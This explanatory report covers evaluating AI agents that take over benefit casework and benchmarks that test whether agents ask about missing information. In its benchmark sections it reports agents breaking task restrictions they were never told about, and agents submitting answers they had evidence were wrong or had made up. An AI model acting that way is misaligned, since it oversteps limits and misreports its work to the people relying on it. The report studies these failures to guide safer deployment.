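Pilots can also look good because the difficult cases never reach the agent. Managers may exclude appeals and clients with complicated households, and staff may use a tool only when they expect it to work. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a 14-week pilot of a Nava chatbot that explains benefit rules, with 61 caseworkers in six Los Angeles organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, entering an average of 14 questions each. Use declined over time, and the evidence on whether the chatbot made their work less burdensome was inconclusive. These results come only from questions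 that some caseworkers chose to ask, whereas an agent with a whole caseload would have to handle every case.

The child-welfare study shows how such choices can mislead. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports where teams had consulted the risk score with reports where they hadn't. Families whose teams had used the score were less likely to be reported again within two years in one sample, but more likely in another. Teams may have consulted the score on different kinds of reports, so neither comparison can establish the score's effect.

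The same problem arises when the agent hands its hard cases to a person. If an agent is assigned 400 renewals, keeps 300 and gets 297 of those right, it is 99% accurate on the ones it kept, but somebody still has to decide the other 100. The office should report results for every case it assigned to the agent, including those the agent handed to a person.

A random sample may contain too few rare cases to show how well the agent handles them. Of the month's 400 renewals, 12 depend on an outside contact, so a random 100 will include only three of these on average. If the agent gets all three right, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 63%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If it gets 30 out of 30 right, the limit falls to 9.5%. The office should therefore search specifically for these cases, using interviews, observation logs and notes such as "confirmed by phone".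 It can collect 30 from closed files or wait about two and a half months for that many new ones.

Results from a sample like this need reweighting, because it contains far more hard cases than the real caseload.

| What the decision turns on | Cases in the test | Agent right | Share of real caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the file | 40 | 39 | 85% |
| A fact that only the caseworker knows | 30 | 18 | 12% |
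| An outside contact who will act on her word | 30 | 8 | 3% |

The agent is right in 65 of these 100 cases. Weighting each row by its share of the real caseload gives an estimated accuracy of 91%. The office needs the separate rows as well as the overall figure, because a manager who sees only 91% would not know that the agent fails nearly three-quarters of the cases involving a contact. The office should still choose some test cases at random, because it can't deliberately include kinds of cases that nobody has noticed.

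### Harms that arrive late or fall on other people

A pilot can end before anyone discovers its mistakes. A client who wrongly loses a benefit in March may appeal in June, and the office may not hear the appeal until autumn. Some people never appeal. To find mistakes sooner, the office can ring a random sample of clients a few weeks after their cases close. It should also keep following the pilot's clients through at least one more renewal.

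Barres and colleagues also point out that an agent may reach the right recommendation but delay other people or give them unnecessary work. For example, an agent that cannot judge which clients need reminding might ask all 400 for extra proof. Most would send it, and accuracy might even rise, but hundreds of people would spend an evening looking for bank statements. The agent might also send the council 50 requests a month where the caseworker made 12 calls, leaving the housing officer less time for everyone else, including the neighbouring office that serves as the comparison group.

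None of this appears in the office's accuracy figures. The office has to count the agent's requests to clients and other organisations, and ask some recipients how long the requests take to answer.

### Measures and stopping rules

The office should choose its measures before the pilot starts, and record them for the caseworker's cases for a few months as a baseline.

| Measure | Where the figures come from |
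|---|---|
| Wrong closures and wrong approvals | A later check of a random sample |
| Results in cases that depend on unrecorded knowledge | The cases selected on purpose |
| Help from staff, per 100 cases | The help log |
| Cases that the agent passes to a person | The case system |
| Requests to clients and other offices | The agent's messages |
| Clients who stop replying | Follow-up calls |

The office also needs to decide in advance what would make it pause the agent. Otherwise, managers who have paid for the agent will be tempted to explain away each bad month. Suppose an independent reviewer checks 100 random decisions a month, and the office pauses the agent if seven or more are wrong. The caseworker is wrong in 2.6% of renewals. An agent as good as she is would trigger the rule by chance in fewer than 2% of months. The agent in the invented caseload, which is wrong in 8.7% of renewals,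 would trigger it in 78% of months. Weekly checks would catch a bad agent sooner, but they would also cause more false alarms with a good one, because there would be 12 checks a quarter instead of three.

Overall error rates react slowly to rare but serious mistakes, so some rules should depend on single events. The office could stop the agent from closing cases as soon as one client loses housing because of its mistake, or if it reveals an address given in confidence. The office could also pause the handover if the amount of help the agent gets from staff isn't falling. Someone other than the manager who bought the agent should apply these rules. Somebody must also be able to take the cases back, so the office should keep the incumbent's post until the pilot's results are in.

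### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the main federal requirements come from instructions that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to federal agencies. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that both the Biden and Trump administrations set minimum safeguards that agencies must put in place before using AI. The current requirements are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, normally including decisions about eligibility for federal benefits.

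Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, likely effects and costs, and whether the data are good enough for the job. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Later duties include monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

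These requirements don't cover what staff know that is missing from the data. An agency could comply by showing that its files are accurate and up to date, as the fruit packer's file was. A careful official could still use the memo to address this gap. A replay with frozen files would be a reasonable form of testing, and a list of what the files leave out would fit in the section on data quality.

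The memo covers federal agencies, not the state and county offices that decide most food-aid cases. It also doesn't treat AI as high-impact if the output is only a minor part of a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office has already advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer scrutiny.

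A later OMB memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), addresses the problem a little more directly. According to Government Executive (2025), it requires language models that federal agencies use to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. But an agent can acknowledge only a gap that it has noticed, and it may not notice one in the fruit packer's case because the manual appears to settle it.

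The European Union's AI Act classes systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires public bodies to assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must also assign people to oversee the system and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. None of these duties requires them to ask staff what the data omit, and none applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes those used for public benefits.

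The American memo exempts small, short pilots from its minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. These are also the pilots in which staff can most easily make up for what the agent misses. The exemption requires that people be able to opt out where possible. Clients who opt out may be those whose files describe their circumstances worst, so the agency should report how many did and test the agent on closed cases like theirs before it extends the pilot to everyone.

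## Whether agents notice what they do not know

Once staff stop helping an agent, it has to notice when it lacks information it needs, then find a person who can supply it. To test whether agents can do this, several research groups have given them tasks with missing details and, usually, someone to ask.

### Three ways to go wrong

An agent may not notice that it lacks knowledge the job depends on. For example, if it sees on the fifteenth that a fruit packer has sent no payslips, it may apply the rule in the manual and close his case.

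It may also notice and guess. Its working notes might mention that some employers issue payslips late, then conclude that this one probably doesn't.

An agent may also ask the wrong question. If it asks the fruit packer to confirm his address, he will reply, and the agent will still close his case.

The recipient gets the same letter each time, so the office has to read the agent's log to find out what went wrong. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines such logs for everyday tasks on a simulated iPhone. The phone's invented owner, Jordan Avery, has a history of 3,051 events in 26 apps, and each of the 130 requests leaves something out. The agent can work out some of the missing details from the history, such as which restaurant Avery usually books. It can get others, such as how many people are coming tomorrow, only from Avery, who is played by an AI model.

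The researchers call it a *silent default* when the agent never treats a missing detail as something to decide. For example, one agent that had to book a round trip without knowing the dates kept the ones the app had filled in. In a *silent guess*, the agent sees that the detail is missing but picks a value itself. In its reasoning, the model Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking Avery and then guessed.

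Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only Avery knew, and no other model asked for more than 26%. Nearly all of the agents' questions were specific and easy to answer, but between 23% and 40% of their requests were irrelevant, repeated an earlier question, or asked for something they could have found in the history.

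### How HiL-Bench works

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) focus on this judgment in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and hid three to five pieces of information in each, 1,131 in total. About 42% of these gaps are missing values, such as a database task that asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how fast counts as quick. Another 36% are requests with several possible meanings, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

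Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess. They kept a task only if models almost always failed it with nobody to ask, and at least one model could usually solve it when given the missing details.

The agent can question a simulated colleague, an AI model with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A vague request for more information gets no details, and each question can fill only one gap.

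The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap.
- *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions that uncover four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asked three questions, each uncovering a different gap, would have 100% precision and 60% recall, and would score 75%. It would still fail the task, because the right solution requires filling all five gaps.

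The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit an office, because failing to ask a necessary question might cost a client the rent money, while asking a needless one might take a minute of a colleague's time. An office that uses the measure should therefore look at precision and recall separately.

### What HiL-Bench found

The table shows the main results. An agent solved a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

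| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
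| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The fall in solved tasks looks larger than one would expect in casework, because each task has several gaps and the agent must fill all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in database tasks, which have four on average. If it was equally likely to find each gap, its chance of finding all four was 0.61⁴, or about 14%, in one attempt and 36% at least once in three attempts. That is close to the 39.3% it achieved. A renewal usually depends on one missing fact, so an agent with the same recall would do better on it, but an office gets only one attempt at each case.

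In the failed attempts, agents sometimes overlooked a gap in what they knew and sometimes ignored one. When GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude was more likely to realise that it was stuck. But in 8 of the 20 database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong, when it could have asked instead.

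Newer models have replaced all four, and this ability can change quickly between versions. In the benchmark's fuller score table, GPT-5.4 solved 9% of tasks across both kinds and its successor, GPT-5.5, solved 29%, while recall rose from 25% to 53%. Claude improved less, from 24% for Opus 4.6 to 27% for Opus 4.7.

Training can also improve how an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 tasks of each kind in separate runs. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for one that didn't. At the end of each task, it also received points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one was worth 0.55 points, so asking raised the expected score if the chance of finding a new gap was above about 15%. An office whose staff have little time might want a higher threshold.

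After training, the model asked questions that covered more gaps, more of its questions were on target, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved results on coding tasks, and vice versa, but by less than training on the same kind of task. The researchers plot these gains but don't give the numbers in the text. They tested on only 30 new tasks of each kind, so a single task changes the result by more than three percentage points.

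### Newer models and ordinary requests

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on requests closer to ordinary speech. They took 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer, and had an AI model restate each request as four different people might. For example, a retired user might leave out the name of a website or add that she wants to see the price first. The agent could ask up to five questions. Across nine models, the average score fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the restated ones.

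On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of the restated requests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. These figures include some requests with nothing missing, so they don't measure how often the models overlooked a gap. GPT-6 Astra also asked questions for 21.1% of the original, complete instructions, so it was hardly more likely to ask when a request might lack something.

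The nine models asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with what the task required. Some of the questions about things the user had already said were reasonable, because users often wanted to approve an action before the agent took it.

However, in 59.9% of the attempts that scored worse than the original request, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Missing information was not the main reason for the lower scores, since 17.1% of these attempts lost points only on things the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped where the user had asked it to, so these were not really failures.

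*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of ambiguity. Agents received video from a person's wearable camera and used shopping, video and map websites on that person's behalf. In 28 tasks, the request could refer to any of several objects in view, and a single question would settle which one the person meant. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 23 of these tasks and Kimi K2.6 completed 11. When the researchers described the right object in the instructions, GPT-6.1 Terra completed all 28 and Kimi K2.6 completed 26.

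Even Terra's score of 23 may overstate its ability. The researchers scored only the final state of the website, so an agent that guessed the right object got full marks. An agent that asked any question got the same helpful reply.

### When in a task asking helps

Agents can't find some gaps until they have started work. A request for schools with a high overall rating seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 database requests without access to the databases. Its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases first.

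Asking before acting can still work well if the agent has read the background material. Ning and colleagues told two models to study the request and Avery's history, list what they could not work out from the history, and ask about it before using the phone. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85.0% of the details that only Avery knew, up from 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. It also asked many more needless questions, which lowered its precision from 60.4% to 42.5%.

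Simply requiring a question did not help. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before each task, its average score on the restated requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be chance. On complete instructions to take an action, it completed 47.2% instead of 58.3%, because the simulated users answered with new conditions that made the task impossible or stopped the agent from finishing it.

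When information arrives late, an agent can also fail to undo its earlier work. In 98 EgoUseBench tasks, the user changed the request either while the agent was working or after it had finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 73.5% of tasks when the change came during the work, but in 53.1% when it came afterwards. In most of the tasks that it failed only because of the late change, it found a correct new answer but left an old choice in place. For example, it saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts, learned that the user wanted instructions for operating the iron, and saved those without removing the lesson. It also had fewer steps left after a late change, which may explain part of the difference.

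A benefits agent could make the same kind of mistake if it closed a case before the housing officer replied. It might then reopen the case without cancelling the notice it had sent to the landlord. For a renewal, the best time to ask is therefore probably after the agent has read the file and before it does anything that others will act on.

### When nothing looks wrong

A careful reader can see that "quick" needs a definition or that a booking needs a date. The fruit packer's case has no such visible gap, because the manual seems to answer the question.

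The closest comparison is *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prepared seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others had a vague or missing goal, background or restriction. For example, the complete version of one scheduling task forbids the agent to open secret material, and one of the incomplete versions omits this restriction. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

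| What the agent lacked | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The restriction | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents that weren't told about the restriction finished as many tasks as agents with complete instructions, but they broke the rule every time they finished, so their success rate was 0%. This is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the agents had tools that would break the rule and could learn about it only by asking, which they rarely did. Nobody answered questions in this experiment, but the researchers estimated that if every agent that asked had then received the complete instructions, success would have risen only to 3.2%. Since agents with complete instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time, agents missing the restriction must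 have asked in only about 4% of runs. When the goal was missing instead, the same method gives an increase in success from 12.5% to 36.6%, because agents asked far more often when they couldn't tell what to produce.

Ning and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the simulated phone, where agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when Avery's preferred option was unavailable. Agents seem to ask mainly when something stops them, and nothing stops an agent from closing the fruit packer's case or writing to an address that a client has asked the office in confidence not to use.

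Giving agents more complete files may make them ask less about what is still missing. As Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B more of Avery's history, it got more of the inferable details right, but the share of Avery's private details that it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. An office that uploads every old email before a handover could see the same effect.

The tests also give agents a more reliable source of answers than they may have on the job. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague has the right answer to every gap and gives it immediately. Avery's replies were accurate and to the point in 86 of the 89 exchanges that the researchers checked. But after the caseworker has left, there may be nobody who can tell the agent why she held a case open. Even a helpful answer can't give the agent her trained recognition or her standing with the housing officer.

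People may also answer confidently and be wrong. This happened by accident in PersonaCUABench, where 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the original task and 9% contradicted it. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Given the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

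HiL-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can recognize when a task has no missing information, because every task in it has gaps. In the invented caseload, only 60 of the 400 renewals depend on something outside the file. Suppose an agent asks a useful question in 60% of those 60 and a needless one in 10% of the other 340. It then asks 36 useful questions and 34 needless ones a month, so its precision is 51%. If it asks a needless question in 30% of the ordinary renewals, the needless questions rise to 102 and precision falls to 26%. Staff who receive about three needless questions for every useful one may stop reading the questions carefully.

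### A test for gaps that leave no trace

An office can use closed cases to test whether an agent notices these gaps. Interviews, shadowing and replays will already have turned up some cases in which the file alone led to the wrong decision. The office can create more by deleting facts that are on file. If a note says that an employer is always late at harvest, one person removes it and any email or date stamp that reveals the same fact, and a second person checks for anything the first one missed. Deleted facts are an imperfect substitute for unrecorded ones, because a fact that somebody thought to write down may be easier to suspect than one that nobody did.

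The test needs four groups of cases, including some with nothing missing. The results here are invented.

| Group | Example | Agent asked a relevant question before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Visible gap | The rent field is blank | 27 of 30 |
| Faint trace | Payslips have late date stamps in earlier years | 21 of 30 |
| No trace | The employer is late every harvest, but nothing on file shows it | 10 of 30 |
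| No gap | Payslips are missing because the client no longer qualifies | 9 of 30 |

The no-gap cases should look as much as possible like the no-trace cases. On the fifteenth, both files then contain a renewal form, no payslips and the same rule. The agent asked in 21 of the faint-trace cases but only nine of the no-gap cases, so it was probably using the date stamps. It could hardly tell the no-trace cases from the no-gap cases, and a more capable agent would do no better, because nothing in the files distinguishes them. If the agent did ask much more often in the no-trace cases, the office should search those files for a clue it forgot to delete.

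A better model can therefore help when a gap leaves faint traces, but not when it leaves none. The agent will catch more of the gaps that leave no trace only if it checks more often in cases like this, even though some checks will turn out to be unnecessary. The office can see from the test how many of these checks the agent makes now, and how many clients would lose their benefit because it didn't check.

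The agent's decision alone is a poor measure of whether it noticed a gap, because a yes-or-no guess is often right. Ning and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing, where possible, values that differed from the app's defaults. Similarly, the office can choose cases where following the manual gives the wrong answer. It should also check the agent's log for any mention of the gap, though a log may not show everything that affected a decision.

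Somebody then has to play the people whom the agent might ask. The office should vary their replies at random among the no-trace cases:

- The person knows the answer and gives it.
- The person doesn't know.
- The person remembers only that the caseworker "usually left that one open".
- The person is confident but wrong.
- The reply comes after the deadline.

The office records what the agent does next, such as asking the client, passing the case to a supervisor, or closing it as though someone had answered. An agent might do well when somebody knows the answer and badly when nobody does, and the published benchmarks would not show that difference.

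The office should test each case several times, because agents are inconsistent. With incomplete instructions, the model with the highest average success in AM-Bench succeeded at least once in three runs for 39.9% of the task versions, but in all three runs for only 11.0%. The office should also test the whole product it plans to use, with the files the agent will have. Huang and colleagues ran the same five models in four harnesses. In one, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

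## What an agent should do when the knowledge is missing

An agent that suspects a gap still has to decide what to do about it. If the fruit packer has sent no payslips by the fifteenth and the agent thinks there may be a reason that isn't on file, it has at least seven options.

| Option | What the agent would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search further | Look for late date stamps on his old payslips | The answer may not be on file |
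| Ask | Ask him or his employer when the payslips will come | Takes someone's time, and nobody may reply |
| Act on a stated assumption | Close the case and write that the office assumes he has stopped work | He has to read the letter and object |
| Take a reversible step | Renew for one month instead of six | He has to prove his income again soon |
| Hold the case | Leave it undecided until the twenty-fifth | Delays the decision, and may overpay him |
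| Refer it | Pass the decision to a supervisor | Takes more staff time than a question |
| Decline | Report that it can't decide, and stop | Somebody has to notice and take over |

The agent can combine several of these, for example by holding the case and searching old files while it waits for a reply.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when asking has a lower expected loss than guessing. Suppose a wrong decision means a loss of 200 units, a question means a loss of 15, and 10% of decisions are still wrong after an answer because people misremember things. If the agent has a 40% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss is 0.40 × 200 = 80 units from guessing and 15 + 0.10 × 200 = 35 from asking, so it should ask. In a routine renewal with a 2% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss from guessing is only 4 units, which is less than the loss from the question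 alone, so it should not ask. The expected losses are equal when the chance of guessing wrong is 17.5%.

This reasoning goes back to early machines for reading printed characters. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should leave a character to a person. With this *reject option*, the machine passes the character on whenever its chance of error exceeds the cost of passing it on divided by the cost of a mistake. If the cost of passing a case on includes only the question, the threshold in this example is 15/200, or 7.5%. That is too low because it assumes the person is always right. Later research on *learning to defer*, including a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, trains the machine to allow for the person's mistakes. Allowing for those mistakes here raises the threshold to 17.5%.

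The person also has to be reachable. Let *a* be the chance of getting an answer in time, *p* the chance of error without one, *r* the chance of error with one, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent guesses whenever nobody replies, asking pays only when

*a* × (*p* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

If the agent has only a one-in-five chance of reaching someone who knows, the expected cost of asking is 15 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 83, slightly more than guessing. With these figures, asking is worse than guessing whenever the chance of an answer is below one in four, and the agent should then consider holding or referring the case. The costs given below for those two options are also invented.

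| Option, at a 40% chance of error | Immediate cost | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Ask someone reachable one time in five | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| Hold for ten days | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Refer to a supervisor | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Holding works well for the fruit packer because his payslips will arrive by themselves. It would not help the woman whose landlord refuses to confirm her rent, because he will still refuse in ten days. Holding her case costs 30 + 80 = 110, so the agent should refer it.

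### What an answer can change

An accurate answer is worth nothing if the decision would have been the same without it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that measures how much each answer matters. In its 43 tasks, an agent plans such things as delivery routes or nurses' shifts for someone who knows facts that the records lack. Optimisation software calculates the best plan with and without each fact. A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The value of knowing a fact is its *regret*:

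regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Regret is the loss the agent still risks if it picks the safest plan without asking. A regret of zero means one plan is best whatever the missing fact turns out to be. In a task about blending sweets, for example, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

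The same method shows why permission to hold a case is valuable. These losses are invented.

| Decision on the fifteenth | If the payslips are only late | If he no longer qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 200 | 0 |
| Renew for six months | 0 | 150 |
| Hold for ten days | 10 | 30 |

If the agent can only close or renew, the safest choice is to renew, which risks a loss of 150. If it can also hold the case, it risks a loss of only 30. An office can therefore greatly reduce the possible loss by letting the agent hold the case, even without learning anything about the employer. But regret doesn't account for how likely each possibility is, so the office still needs the earlier calculation to decide whether to ask.

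The value of an answer also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about shared rides, learning that one vehicle had to return early had a regret of 0.353 for an agent with only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knew all the other hidden facts. Learning about a 25-minute limit on rides had the opposite pattern, with a regret of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. An agent with a list of questions should therefore reconsider the list after each reply.

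Current models are poor at choosing what to ask. Many of the important facts in Ask2Decide have a "twin", a similar fact about something else that leaves the best plan unchanged. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the important facts before submitting a plan, but also 32% to 41% of the twins. On most of the largest tasks, they showed no real preference for the important facts. The four models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start.

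Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person with the missing facts. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. An AI model playing the same part did this in 7% of replies. The participants were working from notes, so an experienced caseworker might explain more. Still, an agent should ask whether this employer issues payslips late, rather than count on a supervisor who rejects its draft closure to mention the harvest.

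### Learning which questions help

Most offices can't calculate the exact value of an answer, but an agent can learn to estimate it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller when she has to arrive would help the agent choose between them, while asking which airline she prefers would reveal something about her but not which flight to choose.

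CLEAT estimates this difference by trial. From the same point in a task, the agent continues several times after being made to ask a particular question and several times without that requirement. In the second set, it may still ask questions of its own. The question's value is the difference between the two sets' average scores. For example, if the agent succeeds in 70% of attempts with the question and 50% without, the value is 0.2. A small second model learns to predict these values. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

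With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its lead over the best alternative was large in travel planning (63.7% against 50.5%) and tiny in telecoms support (24.9% against 24.2%). When the researchers stopped updating the second model early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. As an agent improves, it may make better use of answers or manage without them, so an office that upgrades its agent should recheck whether it still asks at the right times.

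These tests used simulated people to answer the questions. An office also can't run a live renewal several times to compare the results. It could try the method on closed cases, but only with questions that somebody has since answered.

### Several agents and one person

An office with ten agents may have only one caseworker left to answer their questions. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that share one person's attention, building on older research about when software should interrupt people who may not respond in time. In each period, an agent can search the records, continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each search, interruption, answer and delay carries a penalty in the model.

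Each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is on file. If *p* is the initial chance that it is there, and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if so, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the sixth only 2%. In one of the paper's examples, if the agent has already asked its question and the person is available half the time, a successful search saves 3 units of answering and waiting, and each search takes 0.1 units. Searching is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failed searches.

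In this model, an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. An agent should also be able to keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one example, this lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks few questions therefore does not necessarily use people's time well.

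The order in which the person should answer questions depends on everything in the queue. In the paper's example, one question is urgent but its answer is probably on file, and another is less urgent but probably needs the person. If these are the only two, the person should take the urgent one first. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent of the original two, because the search will probably find the answer to the urgent one and leave the person free for the third.

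Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and it reduced cost by 18% to 31% compared with simple rules such as always asking. In a trial with AI agents doing purchasing tasks, it reduced cost by 11% compared with a rule that ignored the other agents, but only when the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost. That result comes from ten sets of tasks and varied widely. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never guess, so it can't show when a guess would be good enough.

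### How the agent should behave

Whichever option it chooses, the agent should name exactly what is missing. For example, it should write "No rent figure since March, and the landlord has refused to give one" rather than "More information needed", so that the supervisor knows whom to call first without reading the whole file.

The agent should never invent the missing item. If last year's rent was $900, it can show what the benefit would be at $900 and label the figure as an assumption. It must not enter $900 as this year's confirmed rent, because the next reader would have no reason to check it.

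The agent also should not pose as a colleague whom others trust. An email to the housing officer that reads "Rent check needed, as usual" implies that it comes from the caseworker he knows. An honest email would explain that an AI agent now handles these renewals, say which figure is missing and when it is needed, and give the number of a supervisor who can vouch for the request. He may well put that email in the ordinary queue. Pretending to be the caseworker might get a faster reply, but he would probably stop trusting the office once he found out.

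Where the law allows it, benefits should continue while a case is on hold, so that clients don't lose money because the office lacks information. But this can be expensive. Suppose 40 clients a month have sent no payslips by the fifteenth, and only ten of them still qualify. Paying all 40 for ten more days, at $100 per client, would give $3,000 to people who don't qualify. If the office limits the rule to 12 clients with seasonal employers, eight of whom qualify, it overpays only $400 and still protects eight of the ten. The office should also warn clients if they might have to repay the money.

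A referral should go to a named person, with a deadline and a named deputy, rather than to a shared mailbox, where everyone can assume that somebody else will deal with it.

Finally, the agent should log what was missing each time, who supplied it and when, and whether it changed the decision. One answer about the fruit packer's employer may settle the cases of everyone who works there, so the agent should need to ask less over time. Entries need a review date, because the employer may change its payroll system. If the reason for an instruction is something a client said in confidence, the entry should give only the instruction.

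### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Published guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI supports much of this. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers a sample instruction for the agent to ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse, affect shared systems or could be destructive. Another sample tells the agent never to guess missing values when it uses software. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says its models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. It also calls for extra care with steps that are difficult to undo, such as sending an email.

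Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its agents to ask about everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while controlling the effects on the outside world. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming, but warns that stopping at every question would remove most of an agent's usefulness. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Anthropic's post about coding, *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), describes how, when Claude encounters something unknown, it decides based on its best guess of what the user wants.

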